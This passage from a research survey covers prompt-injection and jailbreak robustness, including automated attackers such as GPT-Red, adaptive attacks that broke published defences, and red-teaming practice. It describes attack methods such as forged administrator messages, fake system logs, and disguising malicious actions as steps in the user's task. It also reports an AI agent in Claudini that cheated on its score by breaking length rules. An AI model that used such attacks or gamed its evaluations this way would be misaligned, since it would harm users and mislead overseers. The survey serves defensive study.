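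Practising on the target explains part of this gap. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the human participants when it wrote a single attack without access to the defender. It did much better once it could use the practice tool. GPT-Red did better still with the same number of queries, so its training evidently helped too.

Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not better than people at everything, since people may find situations or classes of attack that it misses. Their comparison couldn't test this because the competition fixed the user's task and the attacker's goal in advance, so neither people nor GPT-Red could come up with new ones.

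The same is true of GPT-Red's attack on a real system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red sent the agent a message with forged details to make it look like it came from a trusted administrator. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. This shows its attacks can work outside the training environment, but OpenAI staff had chosen all three goals and given GPT-Red a description of the system.

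### How robust GPT-5.6 became

OpenAI mixed GPT-Red's injections into the training of GPT-5.6. For one test, Wallace and colleagues ran each attack in a collection from GPT-Red several times against a defender and ranked the attacks by success rate. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out all agentic coding tasks for testing, along with one dataset from each broad type of task, such as web search.

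| Test of GPT-5.6 | Who wrote the attacks | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out attacks, datasets and domains | Mainly GPT-Red | Stronger attacks, new tasks, agentic coding | Resisted more than 50%, and up to 89% |
| Rerun of the competition scenarios | GPT-Red | Tasks and goals | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Fake chain-of-thought, direct form | An attacker that specialised in it | Individual attacks | Resisted 95.9% |
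| Replay of attacks from the competition | People | Attackers and tasks | None succeeded |

The first row shows the weakest results and is probably the most informative, because training on weak attacks and testing on strong ones is a harder test than splitting a collection at random. In the worst case, nearly half of the attacks still succeeded. Some of those may be scoring errors, since Wallace and colleagues warn that noise in the tests sometimes prevents any model from reaching 100%.

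The competition rerun's result is an average over attempts, so GPT-Red probably succeeded eventually in a larger share of scenarios. However, GPT-5.6 faced these attacks without the filters and other safeguards that OpenAI places around it.

Resistance to fake chain-of-thought attacks changed the most. GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of them. Once a developer knows about a technique and can generate plenty of examples, training can evidently make a model resist most new examples of it.

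OpenAI's announcement also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. Failure rates in the company's own tests therefore range from one in 2,000 to nearly one in two, depending on the attacks and tasks.

None of these tests isolates the effect of training on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6 differs from earlier models in many other ways, and Wallace and colleagues report no results for a version trained without those attacks. The earlier models are also imperfect baselines, because OpenAI had been training its production models on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors for about six months.

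### How independent the tests were

Most of these tests used the attacker that supplied the training data, or a closely related one. GPT-5.6 had learned to resist GPT-Red's usual techniques before GPT-Red attacked it in the competition scenarios. The tasks and goals were new, but GPT-5.6 had probably seen many of the techniques in training. The direct injection tests have the same problem, since five of the six sets of attacks came from OpenAI's automated attackers. The sixth was Tensor Trust, a collection of attacks that people wrote in an online game, and GPT-5.6 improved on that too.

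The replayed competition attacks are more independent because people wrote them without help from GPT-Red. But they wrote them before GPT-5.6 existed, so the perfect score shows only that GPT-5.6 resists a fixed set of attacks.

Anthropic, a rival company, reports a more demanding test in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. The test used attacks from a newer competition, organised with Gray Swan, in which people attacked leading models in 28 new scenarios. Anthropic selected 1,130 attacks that worked on many of the models. An attacker using them would succeed within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5.

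Single attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, which is consistent with OpenAI's figure of under 4%, though the scenarios were different. However, attacks written by people worked about equally well on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, which doesn't fit with GPT-Red's results, since it reliably breaks GPT-5.5 and rarely breaks GPT-5.6.

Several things could explain why GPT-5.6 did not pull clearly ahead of GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 had already trained on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors, which may have provided most of the benefit against human attacks. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models through their public interfaces, which may include safeguards that differ between the two. The benchmark also includes tasks in which the model operates a computer through its graphical interface, and GPT-Red has had less training on attacks in images. Still, if resistance to GPT-Red were a good guide to resistance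 to people, GPT-5.6 should have done clearly better. Much of its latest improvement seems likely to be specific to GPT-Red's style of attack.

GPT-5.6 models also differ widely in robustness. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 30.4% of the time against a second version, Terra, and 43.9% against a third, Luna.

### Areas with less training

Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks. Robustness in one of these areas can't be inferred from robustness elsewhere.

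The success rate of prompt injection against the same model can vary widely with how the model is deployed. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model used a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the latter figure to 57.1%. Tests of the coding agent alone would have missed this vulnerability.

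GPT-Red can create attacks as images. In one training scenario, it forged a coffee-shop receipt with the attacker's web address printed on it. An attacker could use the same trick on an email assistant that reads attachments by sending a scanned invoice, and a text-only filter would not detect it.

An attacker can build up to a request over several turns of a conversation. Most of GPT-Red's training covers the simpler case, in which the attacker gets one final message.

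OpenAI also relies on other work to address jailbreaks. It reports using more than 700,000 GPU hours before releasing GPT-5.6 to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. That is a very large search, but GPU hours don't measure how many different techniques it tried. OpenAI also assumes that some attacks will get past the model, so it adds further safeguards that an attacker would also have to get past to cause severe harm.

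### What adaptive tests changed at Google

Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already done something similar, attacking Gemini 2.0 and using what they learned to train Gemini 2.5. They focused on attacks that a criminal could write once and send to many people, since those can do the most damage for the least effort.

Such an attacker does not know what private information each victim has, or exactly what the victim has asked the assistant to do. Shi and colleagues therefore optimise one malicious text, a, over N invented conversations containing fictional secrets. An attacker who sees only the model's output can minimise the share of conversations in which the attack fails:

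L(a) = (1/N) Σ I[a fails in conversation i]

where I equals 1 if the attack fails and 0 if it succeeds. An attacker who can also see or estimate probabilities can minimise

L(a) = −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ(a)

where pᵢ(a) is the probability that the attack succeeds in conversation i. The second measure makes the search easier because it rewards near misses. If a change to the email raises the chance of success from one in a million to one in a thousand, the first measure will almost certainly not register it, whereas the second will fall sharply. Either way, the final test is how often the attack works in conversations that played no part in optimising it.

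Shi and colleagues tested several defences that a developer can add without retraining the model, such as paraphrasing retrieved text or running a classifier over it. Many defences that performed well against a fixed set of attacks failed after small changes to those attacks. Google now continuously runs adaptive attacks against successive versions of Gemini. Without these attacks, it would have greatly overestimated its defences and known less about what to train against.

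The tests also showed that more capable models aren't always more secure. Models that were better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack, presumably because they also followed the attacker's instructions better. A low attack success rate can also mislead developers if the model is weak. An email assistant might fail to forward the invoices only because it can't write a valid command, and the rate may rise when the next version learns to use its tools properly.

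Shi and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes a model harder to attack but is not enough by itself, because nobody can list every possible attack. They recommend defences at every layer of the system, from the model to the hardware.

In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5, an extra layer of defence reduced the number of successful attacks. The attacker was Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that had practised on the same 40 coding scenarios against earlier models. It had 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic reports that when Opus 5 used extended reasoning, 0.56% of Shade's attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Adding probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them reduced these figures to 0.18% and four scenarios.

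The probes may be less effective against an attacker that has practised on them. The number of scenarios is also small enough for chance to affect the results. Against Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, Shade succeeded in eight scenarios without the probes and 11 with them.

### What the training costs

Adversarial training made Mądry and colleagues' image classifier less accurate on ordinary images. But Shi and colleagues report that, with a concerted effort, developers can make a language model harder to attack without noticeable losses on other tasks.

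OpenAI similarly reports in its announcement that normal capabilities were unaffected and that GPT-5.6 did not become robust by refusing legitimate requests. The company tested for over-refusal but gives no figures, so readers can't judge how small a loss the tests would have detected.

Anthropic publishes figures for its finished models, but these don't isolate the effect of adversarial training. It gave each model 61 malicious coding requests and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities, and ran each request ten times. The table shows the results alongside those for prompt injection.

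| Model | Human-written injections, success within 15 attempts | Shade in coding, success per attempt | Malicious coding requests refused | Permitted security requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 89.42% | 99.82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 92.37% | 91.55% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 90.25% | 99.64% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 89.00% | 99.82% |

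Opus 5 resists injections much better than Opus 4.8 and is just as willing to help with permitted security work. A model can therefore become more robust to injections without refusing more of this work.

Sonnet 5 is the exception, failing to complete about one permitted request in 12. Anthropic also found that it refuses such requests more often than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. But it refuses malicious requests more reliably too, so the cause is more likely to be stricter training against misuse by the user than prompt injection training, which addresses a different problem.

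The models also rank differently in the two columns of attack results. Sonnet 5 is the most robust of the four against Shade and the least robust against the human-written attacks. A developer who used only one of these tests to measure the benefit of training could easily pick the wrong model.

Tightening the filters around a model can also block legitimate requests. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that it temporarily chose a wider safety margin against cyber jailbreaks while it works to reduce false alarms from its classifiers. Until that work succeeds, the classifiers will block some users' legitimate requests.

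None of these figures measures the side effect most specific to prompt injection training, that the model may ignore outside text it should use. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an email from Anna, which says that a meeting has moved to Room 4 and that everyone should bring the signed contract. An assistant that has learned to ignore anything resembling an instruction might leave out the contract. A test of over-refusal would miss this mistake because the assistant didn't refuse anything. A better test would measure how often the model completes tasks that depend on requests in emails and documents.

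### Instructions in pasted text

A model can also learn the wrong rule about which text to distrust. Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in its system card, but Anthropic warns in the same card that the new model is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. The weakness seems to be in how it handles text that the user has pasted. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, lists this weakness among the differences from Opus 5 and advises developers to mark pasted text in users' messages.

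Suppose a user pastes a suspicious email containing a planted instruction into the chat and asks the assistant what it means. The email's text is now part of the user's message. If the assistant had fetched the same email with its tool, it might have recognised the planted instruction and ignored it.

Training a model on injections in tool results could teach it a shortcut. In every training example, the malicious instruction arrives through a tool and the legitimate one comes from the user. The model can do well by ignoring instructions in tool results and following the user's message, without learning to identify who wrote each piece of text. SecAlign's model learned a similar shortcut, which was to ignore whatever instruction came last.

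OpenAI's models may be open to the same mistake. Wallace and colleagues describe an instruction hierarchy that gives the system prompt, the developer, the user and the tools different levels of authority. The hierarchy is useful when each source has its own channel, but text that a user pastes in gets the user's authority, no matter who wrote it.

More injections in tool results would probably not fix this, because the shortcut handles all of them correctly. The training data would need examples in which the user's own message contains a stranger's instructions, as well as examples in which the user pastes instructions and wants the model to follow them. Without the second kind, the model might learn to ignore pasted text altogether. In the meantime, marking pasted text can help the model, but only if the application can tell pasted text from typed text.

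## Adaptive attacks on published defences

Most of the results so far come from people who tested their own defences with attacks they chose. Outside researchers have less reason to choose weak attacks. They take a defence with a low reported attack success rate, study how it works, and design attacks to get around it, as Athalye and colleagues did with image defences in 2018.

### Searching instead of replaying

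Suppose the developer of the email assistant tests a finished defence on a fixed list of attacks. An adaptive attacker has a much larger set to choose from, everything he could write, and he searches it while watching how this defence responds.

Static result = share of scenarios in which some attack in A succeeds

Adaptive result = share of scenarios in which the search finds an attack in B that succeeds

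B includes A, so a perfect search would do at least as well as the list. A real search can do worse, and a low success rate is then due to a poor attacker.

Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, explain how this happens when the attacker is a model trained by reinforcement learning. Against a strong defence, nearly all its early attempts fail and earn nothing, so it settles on repeating the few that worked before it has found a good attack. Their remedy rewards varied attempts while successes are rare and also gives each success more weight. If the share of successful attempts, r, is below a threshold τ, a success counts

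1 + (γ − 1)(τ − r)/τ

times as much as usual, where γ might be 5. Against the 8B version of Meta-SecAlign, an attacker with ordinary training stayed near zero, while theirs improved steadily. A developer who had tried only the ordinary attacker would have seen a nearly clean result from a model that can be broken.

Even the improved attacker, PISmith, can fail to start learning. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes another defence against prompt injection, reports that PISmith earned no reward against most of the models and defences tested. *RAISED* rightly does not count this as evidence of robustness. Running PISmith on a positive control, a target known to be vulnerable, would help show whether the attacker or the defence was responsible.

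### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues, whose work appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero. The defences fall into four groups:

- Prompting. Spotlighting marks outside text as untrusted, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after it, and RPO optimises the wording of a defensive prompt.
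- Training. Circuit Breakers trains a model to resist jailbreaks, while StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train against prompt injection.
- Filtering. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor each use a separate model to detect attacks.
- Secret knowledge. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a hidden key while ignoring the incoming text, and raises an alarm if the key doesn't come back. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls anyway, something in the outside text probably caused them.

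Every attacker repeatedly proposed attacks, scored them, kept the best and revised them. The gradient attacker, GCG, targeted only RPO. The reinforcement learning attacker had 32 sessions of five attempts for each example and learned from the results. The search attacker used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite promising earlier attempts and a second model to grade them from 1 to 10. It could query the target up to 800 times per scenario. The human attackers competed for $20,000 in prizes and could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it processed their text.

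The table shows the search attack's results on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The first eight rows use Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta-SecAlign is itself a model, so its baseline is the Llama model it was made from.

| Defence | One fixed template | Search attack | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
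| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| None (Llama 3.3 70B) | 35% | 100% | 14 | 57% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |

Adaptation doesn't explain all of the gap between reported and measured rates. One old template still worked more than a quarter of the time against Spotlighting, PromptGuard or Model Armor, so these defences already gave little protection on this model and these tasks. PIGuard, MELON and Meta-SecAlign show the effect of adaptation more clearly, because they stopped nearly all the template attacks but the search still defeated them.

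Attacks also succeeded more often when the search used details of the defence. On Llama 3.3 70B, it got past MELON 76% of the time without any information about how MELON works. With full details, the success rate rose to 95%, because the search produced instructions that apply only when the agent is working on the user's real request. MELON's second run, which leaves out that request, therefore showed nothing suspicious.

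The reinforcement learning attacker succeeded against Circuit Breakers on every request in HarmBench and against StruQ in every case tried. It also evaded Data Sentinel every time while redirecting the model to a different task. Its scores needed checking, however, because one tactic it found against StruQ raised the score without exposing a meaningful weakness. It repeated a phrase many times, which made the model more likely to echo it.

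In a later comparison of seven defences, six of them from the table, He and colleagues found a smaller gap. On Qwen3-4B, the defences' worst results averaged 21.7% under static attacks and 41.8% under adaptive ones. These figures may still overstate the gap, because the researchers ran the static attacks on all 420 cases but the adaptive attacks on only 40, chosen for being vulnerable.

### People against programs

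Nasr and colleagues compared human attackers with the search attack on 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, and the search attack succeeded in 69% of them.

This comparison favours the people, since up to several hundred of them could try each scenario, while the search ran only once, without restarts. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. So the search was already comparable to a committed individual in 2025, and much of the crowd's advantage probably came from its size. GPT-Red has since done far better than human competitors on a different set of scenarios, although it could practise on the target first.

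### Meta-SecAlign under stronger attacks

The three training-based defences come closest to adversarial training as developers practise it. According to Nasr and colleagues, all three used fixed or weak attacks in training, a weakness familiar from image classifiers. These results are therefore evidence against training without an inner search for strong attacks, but they don't show that self-play of the kind OpenAI uses would fail in the same way.

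He and colleagues add that these models learn to recognise what an injection looks like but never check whether an action follows from the user's request. One attack that got through described the attacker's action in the past tense, as part of an account of work already under way, and contained no commands.

Meta-SecAlign has attracted the most attacks, partly because anyone can download it. *Claudini* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 4.6, designed new attack algorithms. These algorithms use a model's weights to search for a short string of tokens that forces a chosen output.

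1. The agent reads the code and results of 33 published algorithms.
2. It proposes a new algorithm and writes the program.
3. It tests the program with a fixed amount of computing.
4. It studies the result and tries again, for about 100 rounds.

The agents developed these algorithms on three small models unrelated to Meta-SecAlign, using random tokens as the target outputs. The best algorithms still worked on all 50 test instructions against the 70B Meta-SecAlign. The best earlier algorithm had an 82% success rate, even after automatic tuning.

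| Test of Meta-SecAlign 70B | Attack | What the attacker sees | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single instructions | Fixed injections | Nothing | 0.5% |
| Single instructions | GCG | Weights | 47.1% |
| Single instructions | Best earlier algorithm, tuned | Weights | 82% |
| Single instructions | Algorithms designed by agents | Weights | 100% |
| Agent tasks | One fixed template | Nothing | 5% |
| Agent tasks | Search | Outputs and tool calls | 96% |

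The first two rows come from Chen and colleagues, who developed the model, the next two from *Claudini*, and the last two from Nasr and colleagues. The set-ups differ in detail, so small differences between the results would mean little, but these are not small. Anyone who relied on GCG as the strongest test would conclude that the model resists about half of such attacks.

### How new the successful attacks were

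Hardly any of this required new techniques. The agents in *Claudini* made most of their progress by combining parts of published algorithms and adjusting the settings. Their few original ideas were mainly ways to get a stuck search moving again. When Claude started with GCG alone instead of the full library, it did much worse, even with internet access. The strings these algorithms produce are also of a type that Chen and colleagues had tested against, but they are more effective examples of it.

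Nasr and colleagues likewise noticed no completely new strategy among their search attacks, though they looked only briefly. These attacks included encodings, foreign languages, forged system logs and fake completions, all already public. Many successful attacks presented the action the attacker wanted as a necessary step in the user's task. For example, if the user asks the email assistant who is attending a meeting, the attacker might write that the full list is available only by emailing a certain address.

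These attacks are mainly new in their wording, not in the kind of harm they seek. New wording is the easiest kind of novelty to train for, so a developer might expect a trained model to handle wording chosen without reference to that model. But an attacker who tries hundreds of wordings and keeps whichever works can succeed with even slight changes. Anyone claiming that a defence generalises should therefore also state whether the test attacks were selected against the finished model.

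*Claudini* treats its results as a lower bound on what AI agents of this kind can do, because each agent had to run a complete attack before learning anything, while a human researcher can test half-formed ideas. Some agents also cheated. In one run, Claude began using longer strings than the rules allowed and reusing its previous best answers, which improved its score in development but not on the held-out tests.

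### What the attacker learns between attempts

An adaptive attacker gets more attempts than a fixed list of attacks allows and can learn from each one. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) separate these two advantages in *Adaptive Adversaries*, a paper presented at the ICML machine learning conference. They built 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another for up to 15 rounds. In one, the attacker controls a support ticket and tries to get the defender to include a referral code in its reply. The attacker sees all its earlier attempts, the defender's replies and their scores, while the defender starts each round with no record of earlier ones.

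Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, for 945 contests in total. The table gives the share of contests the attacker had won by each round.

| Rounds allowed | Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

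A developer who scored only the first attempt would have called all three models nearly immune. Success was still rising when the contests ended, and the limit of 15 rounds was only a matter of computing costs. (The conference abstract from Jain and colleagues gives slightly higher figures, 8.3–19.0% at 15 rounds, which the later version revises.)

Learning from earlier attempts helped the attacker more than repetition did. In a separate test on three scenarios, an attacker that could see its history won 13 of 36 contests, while one that also had 15 attempts but no history won none. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender approved code that the attacker had repaired, but 11 wins to none is still a clear difference.

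Jain and colleagues also saved the input sequences from 62 successful contests and replayed each one three times against every model. The attacks worked in 67% of trials against the model they had originally beaten and in only 12% against the others. Success against other models varied widely. Sequences developed against GPT-5.4 succeeded in 26 of 36 trials against Gemini, while those developed against Gemini succeeded in 6 of 114 against GPT-5.4. A static set of attacks collected from one model can therefore make another look far safer than it is.

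### Whether real attackers could do this

The main objection to these experiments is that they give the attacker unrealistic advantages. A stranger who writes to the email assistant doesn't have its weights, can't read its reasoning, and may never learn whether his message had any effect. Somebody might also notice him after hundreds of failed attempts.

The number of queries is the weakest part of this objection. Against the defences in the table from Nasr and colleagues, the median successful search took between 14 and 46 queries, and the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, a number that anyone with a paid account could send.

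The attacker's level of access matters more. GCG and the algorithms in *Claudini* need the weights, so they are realistic attacks on Meta-SecAlign and other downloadable models but not on a model that its developer keeps private. The search attack doesn't need the weights, but it used the agent's outputs and, for filters, the filter's confidence score. An outside attacker gets this feedback only if he can practise on his own copy of the assistant. With a commercial product he often can, by signing up and playing both sender and victim until an attack works. He then sends that attack to other people. The replay results suggest that this works fairly well if he practised on the model the victim's assistant uses, and badly if he practised on a different one. However, those trials kept the scenario the same, and a real victim's mailbox would differ from the attacker's.

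Attackers also benefit from unlimited attempts against a defender that doesn't remember earlier ones. When Jain and colleagues let the defender remember earlier rounds, the attacker's success rate fell from 57% to 31%, and it was 15% when they also told the attacker that it was in one continuing conversation. An assistant that handles each email separately is closer to the 57% case, while one that remembers previous messages from the same sender is closer to the other two.

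The experiments therefore overestimate what a stranger can do to one victim without preparation. They give a much better estimate of what a criminal who takes time to prepare could do before contacting anyone, and that is the attacker a developer of a widely used product should worry about.

### Whether a broken defence still helps

Some of the 12 defences may still stop most attackers, even if an expert can break them. The fixed template succeeded 30% of the time against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro and never when the model was defended by MELON or PIGuard. Either defence would stop a careless criminal who copies an attack from the internet.

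Some defences barely increased the number of queries an adaptive attacker needed, while others roughly tripled it. Spotlighting raised the median from 13 to 14. The median was 37 for Meta-SecAlign, compared with 14 for the Llama model it came from. PIGuard raised the median to 46 and stopped the attacker's search completely in 29% of scenarios, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. The medians somewhat understate the attacker's effort because they leave out scenarios in which the search never succeeded.

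Tripling the number of queries needed to develop an attack matters less if the attacker can reuse it on many victims. If he needs q queries and then sends the attack to V victims, he makes q/V queries per victim, so tripling q would hardly matter to someone who targets 10,000 people. It would matter more to an attacker who has to experiment on a live target, because each failed message is another chance to be caught.

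Some simple measures also work well against particular attacks. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph to the defender's instructions, telling it to trust the main task over later additions that contradict it. In a scenario where a paper's author forges improved review scores, successful attacks fell from 13 in 45 to none. In another scenario, where the attacker wants a previous user's password, successful attacks stayed at 18 in 45. The attacker had 15 rounds in each contest, and a longer search might have found a way around the paragraph.

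### Academic defences and production models

The published defences may have fallen so easily partly because academics with small budgets made them. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, attacks succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence in 75% of scenarios, compared with 96% for Meta-SecAlign, and the fixed template never worked on GPT-5 Mini. OpenAI's own training protected its model better than Meta-SecAlign's did, though a 75% failure rate is still poor.

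Production models have improved since. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones at Google DeepMind. Their attacker consists of 16 agents that share notes and a leaderboard of the best attempts. Each agent can test 20 attacks per scenario, for a total of 320 queries. The researchers disabled Google's protections outside the model. The table shows the share of 100 scenarios in which an attack succeeded.

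| Model under attack | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |

Gemini 4 Argon is far more robust than the others, but its measured robustness depends on the attacker and the number of queries. A developer who tested it with only the weaker attacker would have reported a perfect score. With the stronger attacker, roughly doubling the queries raised the attack success rate from 13% to 34%. The stronger attacker was better at making its instruction look like a step the user's task depended on, the same approach that worked against the 2025 defences. A low attack success rate therefore goes out of date as attacking models improve, even if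 the defended model does not change.

These figures probably overstate the danger to a real user. The attacker's goals were harmless actions unrelated to the task, such as logging someone's blood pressure, so a model could not reject them as harmful. The attacker also received partial credit for near misses, which a real attacker would not. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals to test whether models follow the right person's instructions, and they note that several harmless actions can add up to a harmful one.

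They also ran a smaller test on the 80 AgentDojo scenarios that Nasr and colleagues had used. A version of their attacker targeted Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's external protections switched on, and succeeded in 6 scenarios within 25 queries. In 2025, the search had broken undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro in about half of the scenarios within 13 queries. The attackers differ, so the comparison is rough, but a production system in 2026 seems much harder to break quickly than a bare model was a year earlier.

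### Defences outside the model

Nearly all the broken defences rely on a model to recognise an attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compares nine configurations under more than 20,000 adaptive attacks aimed at extracting secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. One defence used ordinary program code to check the output before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Code can search for a secret that the developer supplies in advance, but it would be harder to write code that decides whether an email assistant should forward an invoice.

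Other designs limit what an agent may do. Some make the agent plan its actions before it reads any outside text, so that an injected instruction can't add a new action. Nasr and colleagues didn't test these because the design would have blocked their attacks in most of the scenarios. They note that such defences suit only some tasks, since an assistant often has to read an email before it can know what to do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a test for defences that control an agent's actions. In this test, the attacker knows the rules, forges the apparent source of text, and tries to talk the user into approving a harmful step. According to the paper, it was unknown as of June 2026 whether these defences would survive a strong attack of this kind.

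## Expert exercises, bounties and public competitions

Researchers who attack a published defence choose their own target, methods and deadline, whereas a developer preparing a release has to organise the attack on its own system. It can hire experts, pay invited outsiders a bounty for the flaws they find, or hold a competition open to anyone. In each case, its rules determine much of what the attackers can find.

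### How an exercise runs

An expert exercise has roughly eight stages. For each stage, the table gives one choice the developer of the email assistant might make and something that choice would leave out.

| Stage | Possible choice | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The language model alone | Flaws in the filters, tools and ordinary software around it |
| Threat model | A stranger who sends emails | Calendar invitations, and users who attack their own assistant |
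| People | Six security specialists | Harms that only a doctor or a speaker of another language would notice |
| Access | What an outsider can see | Attacks that need the model's weights or reasoning to develop |
| Time | Two weeks | Attacks that take longer to develop |
| Scoring | Whether private data leaves the mailbox | A forged resignation, or a misleading summary |
| Report | A list of successful attacks | How many attempts failed, and so how rare success is |
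| Retest | The same attacks again | New versions of them, and flaws that the repair created |

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft red-teams its AI products. By October 2024, its AI red team had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products. For each attack, the team records the system, the actor (the person the testers imitate), the techniques, the weakness that let the attack work, and the impact. In an indirect prompt injection against an email assistant, for example, the actor is a scammer and the weakness is the model's difficulty in telling instructions from data. The impact depends on what happens when the user clicks the malicious link in the assistant's summary.

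The team plans backwards, from the impacts that would matter to the ways an attacker could cause them. This saves effort because the team can skip attacks that can't work on the system. For example, a small model that can't decode base64, a way of encoding text, doesn't need to be tested with base64 attacks. But because somebody has to think of the impact first, this method seems unlikely to find a kind of harm that nobody on the team has imagined.

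The scope of an exercise matters because the flaw may not be in the model. In one Microsoft red-teaming operation, a video-processing application relied on an outdated component that let an attacker reach internal resources by uploading a specially made file. Prompting the model would not have revealed this flaw. In another operation, a model usually refused illegal requests typed as text but often complied when the requests were written on an image.

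A threat model that includes only attackers leaves out the harmful output that ordinary users can trigger. Microsoft's testers have played users in distress to see how a chatbot responds, and have asked an image generator for pictures of secretaries and bosses to see which gender it gave them. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident.

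Participants' expertise and the time they have both limit what an exercise can find. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* examines six exercises, most of them by AI companies. Crowd workers with little time kept returning to harms that were easy to produce, so harder ones may have gone untested. Subject experts usually had fewer restrictions and explored risks in more detail. Microsoft also needs experts to score responses in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where it finds language models less reliable. It lets the models judge simpler matters, such as whether a response contains hate speech.

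Microsoft's red team only finds flaws, and the product teams repair them. For its Phi-3 language models, the company alternated attacks and repairs over several rounds. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeating the cycle because a repair can introduce new risks.

### People against programs in 2024

In 2024, researchers mostly tested defences with automated attacks that sent a single message. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, compared these attacks with those of experienced human testers from Scale AI, which does red-teaming for AI developers. The comparison used 240 harmful requests and four defended versions of Llama 3 8B.

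1. A tester has up to 30 minutes to get a harmful answer through an ordinary chat window, with as many messages as he likes.
2. If he only partly succeeds, another tester starts from scratch without seeing his attempt.
3. A reviewer checks each claimed success. If the reviewer rejects it, a third tester tries, and another reviewer checks the result.
4. GPT-4o judges the attacks that the reviewers approved.

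Against three of the defences, people's success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. Automated attacks had a reported success rate of 0% against the fourth defence, CYGNET, but people broke it on 70.4% of requests. A successful jailbreak took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence. CYGNET had resisted automated attacks better than RR, a related defence, but people broke CYGNET more often, so the automated tests ranked the two wrongly.

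In this comparison, people could send several messages but the programs could send only one, so the gap between them doesn't measure human ingenuity alone. About 92% of the successful human jailbreaks took more than one message. Li and colleagues didn't test people limited to one message or programs allowed several. They left out Crescendo, an automated attack that works over several turns, because its code was not yet public. Microsoft has since added it to PyRIT, its free red-teaming toolkit.

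Attack programs have largely caught up with people. The search attack by Nasr and colleagues roughly matched a committed individual in 2025, and GPT-Red has since far outscored people, though in both cases people had set the goals. The 2024 result is now out of date as a ranking of people and programs, but it is still a good reason to distrust a defence that has been tested only against single messages.

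### A private bounty and a public challenge

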